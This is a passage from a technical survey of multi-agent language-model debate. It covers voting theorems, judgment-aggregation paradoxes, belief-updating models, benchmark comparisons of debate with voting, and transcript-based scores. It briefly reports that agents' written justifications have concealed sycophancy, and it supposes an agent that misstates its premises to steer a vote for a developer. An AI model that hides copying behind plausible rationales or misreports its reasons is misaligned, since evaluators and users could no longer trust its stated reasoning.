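- Positive responsiveness: if the result is yes or a tie, and one agent moves towards yes while nobody else changes, the result becomes or remains yes. The same holds for no.

The proof starts with anonymity, which implies that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose two agents vote yes, two vote no and a fifth abstains. If they all reverse their votes, the counts stay the same, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality also requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If the fifth agent now votes yes, positive responsiveness makes yes the winner, and further yes votes cannot change that. The same reasoning works for any number of agents.

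Positive responsiveness is stronger than monotonicity because it also requires a single changed vote to break a tie. A rule that declares a tie unless one answer has two-thirds support is monotone but not positively responsive, since the result is still a tie when the vote moves from 5–5 to 6–4.

List and Pettit, in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe May's conditions as attractive and minimal. A designer who accepts them can use the theorem to justify ending a yes-or-no debate with a majority vote. But each condition can be wrong for a particular group of agents. Neutrality is a poor choice if one mistake is much worse than the other, which is why criminal trials often require more than a simple majority to convict. Anonymity gives four copies of one model four votes, even if they all make the same error. The theorem does not cover a choice among three answers, such as 20, 40 and 50,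 and it does not guarantee that the majority is right.

### When majorities contradict themselves

A group that has to explain its decision must settle more than one question. Suppose three agents are considering a ban on building along a stretch of the Miami coast. P is the claim that serious flooding is likely there, and Q is the claim that a ban would prevent much of the damage. All three agree that the city should adopt the ban if and only if both claims are true.

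| | P | Q | P and Q (adopt the ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Agent 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Agent 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for the ban and rejects the ban. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The Belgian regions in Moen's example instead agree on the conclusion but not on the reasons.

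Six of the 64 possible groups of three agents produce the dilemma, since each agent can hold one of four combinations of views on P and Q. List reports in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that the share approaches 25% as the group grows, if all combinations are equally likely. After a debate the combinations are not equally likely, so the figure can't predict how often real groups of agents will contradict themselves.

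A different voting rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments: an impossibility result*, proved that three or more agents who judge connected claims like these cannot have a procedure that meets all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure accepts every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- Anonymity: all agents have equal weight.
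- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the agents' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- Decisiveness: for every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation.
- Consistency: everything the group accepts can be true at once.

The Miami example is enough to prove the theorem for three agents. Two agents accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat these three claims alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, decisiveness requires it to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction. The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so changing the threshold cannot avoid the contradiction.

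A designer must therefore give up one of the conditions. Giving up anonymity achieves little. Dietrich and List later proved that the remaining procedures either always adopt one fixed agent's judgments or always adopt the opposite of those judgments, as List describes in *Collective Wisdom*. Giving up decisiveness is more useful. In the Miami example, a group that accepts a claim only with more than two-thirds support never contradicts itself, but it would also reach no judgment on P, Q or the ban.

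List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority judgments are also consistent when the agents can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of agents, the majority then always agrees with the middle agent, whose judgments are consistent. The agents in the Miami example can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one of the three claims and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

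Discussion may help to create this order, and List cites some evidence that deliberation among people does so for preferences. If so, debate can be useful even without consensus. But agents that copy one another's judgments also fit this order perfectly, so consistent group judgments are no evidence that the agents discussed anything well.

### Voting on reasons or on the conclusion

The remaining option is to give up systematicity and treat reasons differently from conclusions. In premise-based voting, the agents vote on P and on Q, a program derives the conclusion, and the city adopts the ban. In conclusion-based voting, the agents vote only on the ban, and the city rejects it. The agents' judgments are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which procedure the designer chooses.

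Premise-based voting gives the user an explanation that supports the decision. But the group may adopt a conclusion that most agents reject, as it does here. The result also depends on who chooses the premises, which in an AI system is usually whoever writes the prompts. Conclusion-based voting follows what most agents think the city should do, but gives no collective reasons for it.

Which procedure is more accurate depends on where the agents are reliable. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each of three agents judges each claim correctly with probability 0.65, independently. A single agent then accepts "P and Q" with probability 0.65² = 0.4225, which is worse than a coin toss. The two procedures reach the right conclusion with these probabilities:

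Premise-based: (3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³)² ≈ 0.52  
Conclusion-based: 3 × 0.4225² × 0.5775 + 0.4225³ ≈ 0.38

With 101 agents, the figures are over 99% and about 6%. Premise-based voting is much better here because the majority corrects individual errors before the program combines the claims. But it also accepts more false conclusions. If P is true and Q is false, three agents wrongly adopt the ban about 20% of the time with premise-based voting and 13% with conclusion-based voting.

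The advantage reverses when the conclusion is easier to judge than the reasons for it. List gives the example of a committee that must decide whether a space shuttle is safe. If a part is faulty, each expert will probably realise that something is wrong but probably won't identify the right part. When the committee votes on each part separately, it may find no fault in any of them and declare the shuttle safe, although most members think it is not. A group of agents reviewing a long computer program could make the same mistake.

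Premise-based voting also gives participants a reason to misreport their views. List illustrates this with the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which debated whether to have two legislative chambers. In Jon Elster's account, the members formed three roughly equal groups. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought a second chamber would provide it. The radicals also wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. The reactionaries agreed with the moderates that a second chamber would bring stability, but they did not want stability. The Assembly voted on the conclusion and rejected the second chamber. If it had voted on whether stability was desirable and whether a second chamber would provide it, honest majorities would have accepted both premises and so approved the chamber. The radicals would therefore have had a motive to deny that they wanted stability.

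Agents working on a sum have no such motive unless someone gives them one, but an agent told to act for a property developer might have one. In the Miami example, Agent 2 could block the ban by claiming to doubt that floods are likely. If every agent cares only about the conclusion and votes to get the one it wants, premise-based voting produces the same decision as conclusion-based voting, and the reasons it records are false.

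### Combining judgments about arguments

Awad and colleagues extend the voting approach to debates in which arguments attack one another. All agents share a map of the arguments and attacks, and each agent labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. An agent must accept an argument if it has rejected every argument that attacks it, must reject the argument if it has accepted at least one attacker, and must otherwise label it undecided. A program then gives each argument the label that most agents chose, provided there is no tie.

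The monotonicity condition for argument labels applies to each argument separately. If some agents switch to the label the group already gives an argument, the group's label must not change. The plurality rule satisfies this condition because such a switch only adds votes to the winning label and takes them from other labels.

A monotone rule can still produce an indefensible result. The next table adapts a murder case from Awad and colleagues and uses a pattern of votes from one of their proofs. A witness statement and fingerprints each attack the presumption that a suspect is innocent. Other arguments on the map, such as poor light at the scene, allow an agent to reject either piece of evidence.

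| | Witness | Fingerprints | Presumption of innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Agent 2 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Agent 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Group | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The group no longer presumes the suspect innocent, although it has rejected both pieces of evidence against him. Awad and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid such results in general. If the number of agents is divisible by three, there are maps of arguments for which no rule can at once treat all agents alike, treat all arguments alike, always return a permissible set of labels when there are no ties, and use only labels that at least one agent chose. In the murder case, all three arguments have one vote for acceptance and two for rejection, so a rule that treats arguments alike must give them the same label. The only permissible choice is to mark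 all three undecided, a label no agent chose. That still seems a sensible report from a group that can't agree on which evidence to believe.

The plurality rule never accepts both an argument and one of its attackers. Its labels are also always permissible on maps where each argument has at most one attacker that could be undecided. The second guarantee does not cover debates where several objections to the same claim could be undecided.

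The shared map is a strong assumption, because agents may disagree about whether one claim bears on another. Ganzer and colleagues let participants rate both statements and the connections between them, and do not require their ratings to be consistent. For example, a resident may want a new sports centre, believe it would spoil the neighbourhood's historical character, and dislike that consequence. Some of their rules combine people's direct opinions of a statement with the opinions implied by their views of its consequences, and these rules can violate monotonicity. An earlier version, *A model to support collective reasoning* (2020), gives a counterexample in which direct support for a statement does not fall, but the group's rating of it drops from 1 to 2α − 1, where α is a setting of the rule between 0 and 1. This need not be a defect, since a proposal's rating ought to fall if people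 come to think worse of its consequences.

### When a debate comes before the vote

A monotone final vote does not make the whole debate monotone, because changing one opening position also changes the arguments that others hear. Suppose three agents must decide whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. Agent 1 says yes. Agent 2 says no, because a sign gives the limit as 30 tonnes. Agent 3 says no, because the bridge is old. Agent 1 replies that the sign predates work that raised the limit to 50 tonnes. The other two change their minds, and the group votes yes.

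Now suppose Agent 2 misses the sign and first answers yes. Nobody mentions the sign, so Agent 1 never brings up the later work. Nobody answers Agent 3's point about the bridge's age, and it persuades Agent 2.

| | Opening positions | Final positions | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 opens with no | Yes, no, no | Yes, yes, yes | Yes (right) |
| Agent 2 opens with yes | Yes, yes, no | Yes, no, no | No (wrong) |

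An extra opening vote for yes changed the group's answer from yes to no, although the final vote was monotone in both cases. If x stands for the opening positions, G for the debate and V for the vote, the group's answer is V(G(x)), and May's theorem concerns only V. The group's answer is sure to be monotone if V is monotone and G is too, meaning that an extra opening yes never changes any agent's final position from yes to no.

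Requiring monotonicity of the whole debate would be a mistake. Agents that just adopt the majority answer from the previous round meet the requirement, since an extra yes can only make them more likely to say yes. The agents at the bridge violated it because they responded to arguments. The second debate went wrong because a relevant fact never came up, and no rule for counting votes can fix that.

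Awad and colleagues state that their analysis treats arguing and voting as separate steps done by different people, as when a jury votes after lawyers have argued. In multi-agent debate, the same agents do both, and each may change its judgment because of what the others said or merely because of how many said it. The theorems take the finished judgments as given. Three votes for the answer 20 may come from three separate calculations or from two agents copying a third, and any rule that uses only the votes must return the same result in both cases.

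## Mathematical models of when debate improves a group's answer

Whether debate improves the judgments agents bring to a vote depends on how they change their minds after reading their peers' responses. Theorists have modelled this in several ways, and their assumptions determine whether debate beats a simple vote or adds nothing to it.

### Averaging opinions

In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot modelled a group of agents that each hold a number, such as an estimate or a degree of belief. In every round, each agent replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and the others'. The weights are fixed and express how much the agents trust one another.

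Suppose two agents estimate how many homes a storm would flood. Agent A starts at 900 and weights its own estimate 0.8 and B's 0.2. Agent B starts at 300 and weights its own estimate 0.6 and A's 0.4. After one round, A's estimate is 0.8 × 900 + 0.2 × 300 = 780 and B's is 0.4 × 900 + 0.6 × 300 = 540.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| Round one | 780 | 540 | 240 |
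| Round two | 732 | 636 | 96 |
| In the long run | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The gap shrinks by 60% in every round, so the agents are bound to approach agreement. If A gives B's estimate the weight a, and B gives A's estimate the weight b, they approach

(b × 900 + a × 300) / (a + b) = (0.4 × 900 + 0.2 × 300) / 0.6 = 700.

This formula does not include the true number of homes. If that number is 300, B started with the right answer and gave it up, and if it is 700, the agents reached it by luck. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) cites DeGroot's result as an early sign that a group whose members exchange information only with one another will settle on a value fixed by their initial opinions.

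Averaging still helps when the agents' errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. But a program could average the opening estimates without a debate. When agents choose among fixed answers, the equivalent is a vote on their opening answers, and debate has to do better than that vote to justify the extra computation.

### Adding up the answers

Choi and colleagues model an agent that chooses among K answers and holds a positive weight for each. In technical terms, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities. If α₁ is the weight on the right answer, the agent gives that answer with probability

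p = α₁ / (α₁ + … + α_K).

After each round, the agent takes the answers it has read and its own last answer, counts how many support each option, and adds those counts to its weights.

An agent answering a question with two options might give the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. If it is in a group of five identical agents that all see one another's answers, it reads five answers, including its own, and each is right with probability 0.6. Each answer adds 1 to the weight of the option it supports. On average three of the five are right, so the expected weight on the right answer is 3 + 3 = 6 out of a new total of 5 + 5 = 10, and the expected belief is still 0.6.

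The same thing happens with any starting weights. If S is the agent's total weight and N the number of answers it reads, then

expected new belief = (pS + pN) / (S + N) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The agent's belief changes from round to round, but it is about as likely to move away from the truth as towards it. The table lists every possible result of the first round, and its last column shows the chance that a majority of the five agents would be right if they voted after updating.

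| Right answers among the five | Chance of this | New belief | Chance that a vote is then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

If the five agents vote on their opening answers instead, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

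Voting raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.68 because the opening answers are independent. A vote after one round of debate does slightly worse, because all five agents now share the same belief, which luck has pushed up or down. Its chance of being correct is 0.67, the average of the table's last column weighted by the chances in the second.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one to begin with. If five agents each have a 0.4 probability of being right on a two-way question, their majority is right only 32% of the time. With more than two options, the right answer can win in a large enough group even if each agent is less than 50% likely to choose it. Choi and colleagues prove a general guarantee, but only for groups of more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. With four options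 and a lead of ten percentage points, that is more than 400 agents. Smaller groups may also benefit, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The martingale result assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, and for an agent that reads only its own last answer. It may not hold for agents in a chain or a ring, because neighbours soon hold different beliefs. If two agents with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8 and equal total weights read each other, the first belief rises in expectation and the second falls, while their expected average stays at 0.7. The expected update is the same as DeGroot's averaging, except that agents trust their own view more as their weights build up.

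### The seven-benchmark comparison

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning (two sets) and human preferences between chatbot replies. Each group had five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, both small models from 2024. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent saw all the others' responses and the group voted at the end.

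| | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.721 | 0.769 | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| Llama | 0.620 | 0.724 | 0.693 | 0.676 |

The largest difference was in arithmetic, where the Qwen agents scored 99% by voting without debate, 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. Debate did better on some tasks, such as everyday-knowledge questions, where Qwen scored 86% after two rounds and 83% by voting. In smaller trials with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and with three copies of GPT-4, voting scored about the same as debate in which every agent saw the others' answers. All the models tested are much weaker than those of 2026, so the gap may differ in size for newer models.

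Some earlier evidence for debate may have come from how programs extracted the agents' answers. Using the extraction method from Du and colleagues' work on school mathematics, Choi and colleagues found that debate beat voting by 75% to 67%. When they told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, voting led by 94% to 89%.

The evidence for the martingale itself is mixed. If it holds, the average accuracy of individual agents should stay flat from round to round. For Qwen on one set of everyday reasoning problems, accuracy moved only from 79.0% to 78.7% over five rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. The series also appears to start after the first exchange. In arithmetic, a single Qwen agent working alone averaged 81%, but the series begins at 54%. If that reading is right, accuracy fell sharply during the first exchange, and the martingale does not hold there.

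A more direct test supports the model better. Choi and colleagues stopped debates on formal logic at a given round, ran the next round five times, and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before it. In six such comparisons, the two figures never differed by more than 0.023. This doesn't show that agents count one another's answers, because accuracy would also stay flat if they ignored their peers entirely.

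The theorem's main limitation is that its agents respond only to answers. In the second group of the 20-40-50 example, Agent 3 moved to 40 because an explanation convinced it, which the counting model cannot represent. The theorem is best read as a conditional claim that debate will not make agents more accurate if they merely count their peers' answers.

### Groups that settle on a shared view

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) presents a model in which the content of a message does matter. It assumes that an agent first infers the idea behind a question, called a latent concept, and then answers based on that concept. In the treasure-chest problem, one concept would be the correct reading, and another would be the mistaken reading in which one also subtracts 35 from the emeralds. Each peer's message makes some concepts more plausible to the agent and others less so.

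Suppose, for example, that the question alone makes the right reading four times as plausible as the wrong one, and each message based on the wrong reading halves those odds. After two such messages the agent is undecided, and after three it favours the wrong reading by 2 to 1. After ten, the odds are 256 to 1 against the right reading, and the wording of the question hardly matters any more.

Estornell and Liu prove three results from this model. First, as the number of similar messages grows, an agent's next answer comes to depend only on the concept those messages share. Second, when all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that the group's favoured concept changes between rounds approaches zero as the group grows. Third, the more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate. Estornell and Liu think adding agents is unlikely to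 help, since models trained on similar data tend to have the same misconceptions.

The first two theorems apply as the number of agents grows without limit, but most of the debates described so far have three to seven agents. The theorems also don't imply that the shared view is wrong. If most agents start with the right reading, the same process spreads it to the rest. In large groups, this model behaves much like a majority vote, including when the majority is mistaken. The counting model also predicts that beliefs barely change in large groups of copies, because if 500 agents each have a belief of 0.6 in the correct answer, about 300 will answer correctly each time. But its agents remain at 0.6, while the agents in Estornell and Liu's model become nearly certain.

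### What a closed group can know

Shin asks a different question, namely how much the agents' messages still reveal about the evidence they started from. Suppose the evidence E consists of three unrelated facts, each equally likely to be true or false, which amounts to three bits of information. If the opening messages report only two of the facts, they carry two bits. Agents who from then on see nothing but one another's messages can only guess at the third. In symbols,

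I(E; O₀) ≥ I(E; O₁) ≥ I(E; O₂) ≥ …

where Oₜ stands for all the messages in round t, and I is mutual information, the amount by which reading the messages reduces uncertainty about the evidence. This follows from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. A bare yes-or-no vote carries at most one bit, however rich the evidence was.

The inequality is sound when its conditions hold, but many debates don't meet them. The agents must receive the evidence only once, and each round must depend only on the previous round's messages. In the debates run by Choi and colleagues, the prompt repeated the whole question in every round, so any evidence in the question stayed available. Shin explicitly exempts debates of this kind. Another condition is that all agents share one model, though Shin concedes that closed groups that mix models can't gain information about the evidence either.

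Shin also claims that information must fall whenever a round maps different sets of messages to the same result, as a vote or a summary does. This claim is too strong, because a summary that removes only greetings loses no information about the evidence. The bound applies to the messages taken together, so a single agent can still learn a fact from its neighbour while the group's total information stays the same, as when a fact passes down a chain of agents.

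The bound doesn't limit accuracy either. The opening question about the treasure chest already contained everything the agents needed to reach 595, and the mistaken agent improved without any new information. Conversely, a correct "yes" conveys almost none of the evidence behind it. In Shin's experiments with scientific claims, one form of debate kept 88% of the accuracy that agents had without debate, while a score for how well the evidence supported their reasoning fell by 43%. Under majority voting that score fell almost to zero, as expected, because a vote count contains no reasoning to score.

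### A theorem in favour of debate

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues, contrary to Choi and colleagues, that debate produces a more accurate final answer than a vote on the opening answers. Its agents jointly judge other systems' answers, for instance by choosing the better of two replies. The paper largely uses Estornell and Liu's model but adds some assumptions, most importantly that at least one opening response fits the true concept better than any false one. Hu and colleagues argue that this response shifts the other agents' beliefs towards the truth, so accuracy rises in every round.

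The two theorems make different assumptions about what an agent learns from a peer. Choi and colleagues assume that a peer's answer comes from the same belief the agent already holds, and that the agent simply counts the answer. Hu and colleagues treat each response as separate evidence about the truth, and the agent weighs it by how well it fits each concept.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why a peer's independence matters on a question with two possible answers. An agent assigns probability 0.6 to the right answer, then reads the answer of an independent peer that it knows to be right 60% of the time. If the peer is right, the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 0.69, and if the peer is wrong, it falls to 0.5. The expected belief is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.615, so the agent gains a little on average. If the peer always makes the same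 errors as the agent, its answer adds no information and the agent's belief should stay at 0.6.

The proof has gaps, though. Its first theorem states that a set of responses with at least one that favours the true concept leads to better answers than a set with none. Suppose one response doubles the odds on the true concept and six others each halve them. Together they reduce the odds to 1/32 of their original value. Seven responses that fit both concepts equally well would leave the odds unchanged, even though none of them favours the true concept. Other responses can therefore outweigh one that favours the true concept, as Estornell and Liu's work would suggest.

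The comparison with voting is also faulty. Hu and colleagues assume that the opening vote is about as accurate as the average agent, with an error that becomes negligible in large groups. But if agents are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five agents and about 98% with 101. The error therefore grows from 8 to about 38 percentage points. The argument supports the weaker claim that debate can improve individual agents, but not the claim that debate beats a vote.

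In their experiments, groups of seven debated for up to ten rounds. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate scored higher than voting in 15, lower in six and the same in one. The strongest model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, scored higher with debate on all six benchmarks. Its largest gain, from 77.8% to 81.8%, was on a test of judging whether replies follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on questions about sport. Most differences are small compared with the reported margins of error, but Gemini's consistent gains suggest that a better model may use its peers' responses more selectively.

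### Giving right answers more pull

In the counting model, accuracy rises if right answers influence the reader more than wrong ones. Suppose a share p of the answers an agent reads is right, and it gives each right answer a weight r and each wrong answer a weight w. Its new belief is

p(S + Nr) / (S + N(pr + (1 − p)w)),

which is greater than p exactly when r is greater than w. For the agent with weights of 3 and 2 that reads three right and two wrong answers, the results are as follows.

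| How the agent counts | New belief |
|---|---|
| All answers equally | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Right answers double | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 |
| Wrong answers double | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Ignores one of the two wrong answers | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 |

Choi and colleagues first tried a version of this that would be impossible in practice, because it used a program with the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. After five rounds, the Qwen agents' average accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.71 in ordinary debate. That difference of 0.12 is roughly the most one could gain by stopping agents from abandoning right answers.

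Their two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority of the previous round. In the other, it copied that majority 30% of the time. After two rounds, both had an accuracy of about 0.76, above the 0.73 of ordinary debate but below the 0.77 of voting without debate. More conformity made these debates more accurate, which the model explains by the majority being right more often than a single agent. On a two-way question, if five agents are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right 68% of the time. An agent that copies it 30% of the time is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.68 ≈ 0.62. At a starting accuracy of 0.4, the same rule lowers accuracy to about 0.38.

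Agents can also state how confident they are. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the counting model to give confident answers more weight. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises if confident answers are right more often. This condition may fail because language models are often confident when wrong. If wrong answers are stated with more confidence than right ones, the agents move away from the right answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to train small Qwen and Llama models to report their confidence accurately and use their peers' confidence.

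The trained Llama agents scored 35.2% on graduate-level science questions they had not been trained on, compared with 29.0% for majority voting. Much of the gain probably comes from training for correct answers, because Llama agents that learned to combine answers without any reward for accurate confidence scored 35.0% on the same questions, though they also began with more varied answers.

Zhu and colleagues created this variety by drawing ten answers from the model and choosing five with as many different answers as possible. For Qwen, at least one of the five was right 91% of the time, compared with 79% when the five were chosen at random. They say that this improves the starting point but doesn't change the updating. Their proof assumes that a group's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises, which isn't always true. If seven of the ten answers are right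 and the other three are wrong in different ways, choosing for variety selects all three wrong answers and only two right ones.

Consistent with this trade-off, varied openings alone beat voting on several benchmarks but did worse than voting on the broadest one, which covers 57 subjects (74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen, and 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama). In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of opening answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Estornell and Liu propose a related step during the debate, in which a program passes on only the messages that differ most from each other. They prove that this reduces the risk of settling on a misconception that at least half the agents share. This case favours variety because the majority is already wrong.

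Verification is the most direct way to give right answers more influence, because it uses something other than the agents' opinions. In arithmetic, an agent can redo the calculation. For questions about documents, Shin proposes a procedure in which one agent asks which claims look weakly supported and another checks them against the evidence. This restored the score for well-supported reasoning to 98% of its level without debate, so it repaired the damage from debating but did not improve on a single agent. Checking helps only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, because rejecting both equally often would leave the balance of evidence unchanged.

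### Consequences for the criteria

The models give a reason not to treat monotonicity, in the belief-change sense, as a sign of accuracy. Agents in DeGroot's model and in the counting model keep revising their positions without getting closer to the truth on average. An agent that rereads only its own last answer does the same, so experimenters need a self-reflection control to find out whether peers made any difference.

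Responsiveness is more demanding, but it isn't sufficient either. In the counting model, agents revise their answers because of their peers' answers, but accuracy still doesn't improve. Even revisions caused by arguments help only if the agents find good arguments more convincing than bad ones. An evaluator would need to compare how often agents change wrong answers to right ones with how often they do the reverse.

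Openness has no value in a model without arguments. An agent with weights of 300 and 200 has the same belief, 0.6, and the same expected accuracy as an agent with weights of 3 and 2. It looks dogmatic because five peers can move its belief only to between 0.594 and 0.604. Five such agents also stay nearly independent, which preserves the benefit of voting. Stubbornness becomes a disadvantage once peers have good reasons to offer. Finding out whether real agents resemble either kind of agent requires experiments that fit such models to their behaviour.

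DeGroot's model gives an exact measure of each agent's influence, which can be used to assess non-domination. In the flood example, A's opening estimate counts for two-thirds of the consensus and B's for one-third. If their errors are independent, equal weights would be better when A and B are equally accurate, but the two-thirds and one-third weights are the best possible when the variance of A's errors is half that of B's.

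The case for pluralism is stronger, because agents cannot adopt a correct answer that nobody has proposed, and similar messages can outweigh a single correct one. A group with varied answers still needs a way to tell good ones from bad.

Conditional convergence has the clearest support. Agents in DeGroot's model approach consensus whatever the truth is. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues ran debates on a benchmark of difficult judgments, most groups had converged by the second round, with either all seven agents right or all seven wrong. Stability is no better a sign that a group is right, since agents in the counting model settle only because their accumulated weights make each new answer matter less.

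That kind of settling differs from stability as Pitre and colleagues use the term, which is about whether an agent would gain by changing its position. The agents in these models have no preferences, so the proofs do not directly apply to that kind of stability or to agent utility. A contested question, such as the building ban in Miami, may also have no right answer for the agents to reach. DeGroot's averaging can still describe such a debate, and an evaluator could use it to work out whose opening opinion decided the result.

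## Scores computed from a debate's transcript

An evaluator of a real debate has only the transcript of the agents' positions and stated reasons, whereas in the mathematical models the theorist sets how much weight agents give one another. Pitre and colleagues compute six scores from the transcript without needing to know the right answer. Engagement, responsiveness, influence asymmetry and balance measure the process, while stability and welfare measure the outcome. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also separates process from outcome, but it uses logical reasoning problems with known solutions, so it can track how quickly agents approach the right answer.

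### From eight criteria to six scores

For each criterion, Pitre and colleagues ask what would visibly go wrong in a debate that violated it, then choose a formula meant to detect that failure. Criteria share a score when their violations look alike. For example, an agent that keeps ignoring everyone else violates both monotonicity and openness, so the engagement score covers both.

| Score | Criteria it represents | What it uses |
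|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Monotonicity, openness | Size of each stance change, argument quality |
| Responsiveness | Monotonicity, responsiveness | Direction of each change relative to the group, argument quality |
| Influence asymmetry | Non-domination | Direction of each change relative to each peer, argument quality |
| Balance | Pluralism, conditional convergence | Spread of stances in each round |
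| Stability | Stability | Final stances, agents' utilities |
| Welfare | Agent utility | Agents' utilities at the start and end |

Pitre and colleagues note that mapping several criteria to one measure is common in computational and social science. This mapping still loses some distinctions. Engagement counts only changes of stance, though an agent can be open without changing its stance, and balance contains no information about the reasons that conditional convergence depends on.

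The formulas describe A agents debating for T rounds. On questions of opinion, x(a,t) is the stance of agent a in round t, from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". Multiple-choice answers have no such order, so the formulas replace distances between stances with simpler facts, such as whether an agent switched answers and how many peers share its answer.

### The weight for argument quality

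Engagement, responsiveness and influence asymmetry all use a weight q(a,t), the LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for how well a message justifies its agent's answer. A one-point change of stance with a weight of 0.2 counts for a fifth as much as the same change with a weight of 1. Pitre and colleagues use the weight to discount changes that an agent doesn't support with reasons.

Because the weight multiplies a change, it has no effect when the agent keeps its answer. An agent that finds the flaw in a peer's objection and keeps its answer gets no credit for this, even if the judge gives its message a perfect score.

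The weight also measures how well an agent justifies its new position, which may have little to do with why the agent changed its mind. An agent that copies a peer and then writes a plausible rationale can receive full credit from a judge that reads only the transcript. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a study of how one agent's message changes another's decision, cites earlier work in which agents' justifications concealed sycophancy.

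A single score also combines several qualities. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) proposes a way to make agents address specific peer arguments, and it uses an LLM judge to give each reply three scores from 1 to 10. Rebuttal precision measures whether the reply addresses a specific argument and its error. Evidence independence measures whether the reasoning stands without appeals to consensus, and novel contribution measures whether the reply adds a step, an alternative or a check. A good defence of an unchanged answer could score well on all three. A fluent copy should score badly on evidence independence if the judge recognises it as a copy.

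### Engagement

Engagement is the average size of the agents' stance changes, after weighting each change for argument quality:

Engagement = Σ q(a,t) × |x(a,t) − x(a,t−1)| / (A(T − 1))

The sum covers every agent and every round from the second onwards. For multiple-choice questions, the distance is 1 if the agent switched answers and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose three agents discuss a ban on building along the Miami coast. Agent 1 represents non-governmental organisations and strongly agrees, Agent 2 represents a public agency and is neutral, and Agent 3 represents private industry and strongly disagrees. After one exchange, Agent 2 moves to "agree" and Agent 3 to "neutral". The judge gives every message a weight of 1.

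| | Round one | Round two | Size of change | Others' average in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Engagement is (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.0. The maximum on this scale is 4, reached only if every agent jumps from one extreme to the other in every round. On multiple-choice questions the maximum is 1, so the same score means different things in the two settings.

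Without the quality weight, engagement measures only how much the agents change their stances. If each of the three agents picked its second stance at random from the five available, expected engagement would be about 1.73, well above the 1.0 of the group that exchanged arguments. A judge would presumably give random changes low weights, but the formula relies entirely on the judge to do so.

Agents that are right from the start look dogmatic by this measure. In this example, Agent 1 adds nothing to the group's engagement, and an evaluator can't tell from the score whether the agent had the best arguments or refused to listen. If all three agents open with the same answer, the debate ends after round one under the rules that Pitre and colleagues use. T − 1 is then zero, so engagement is undefined.

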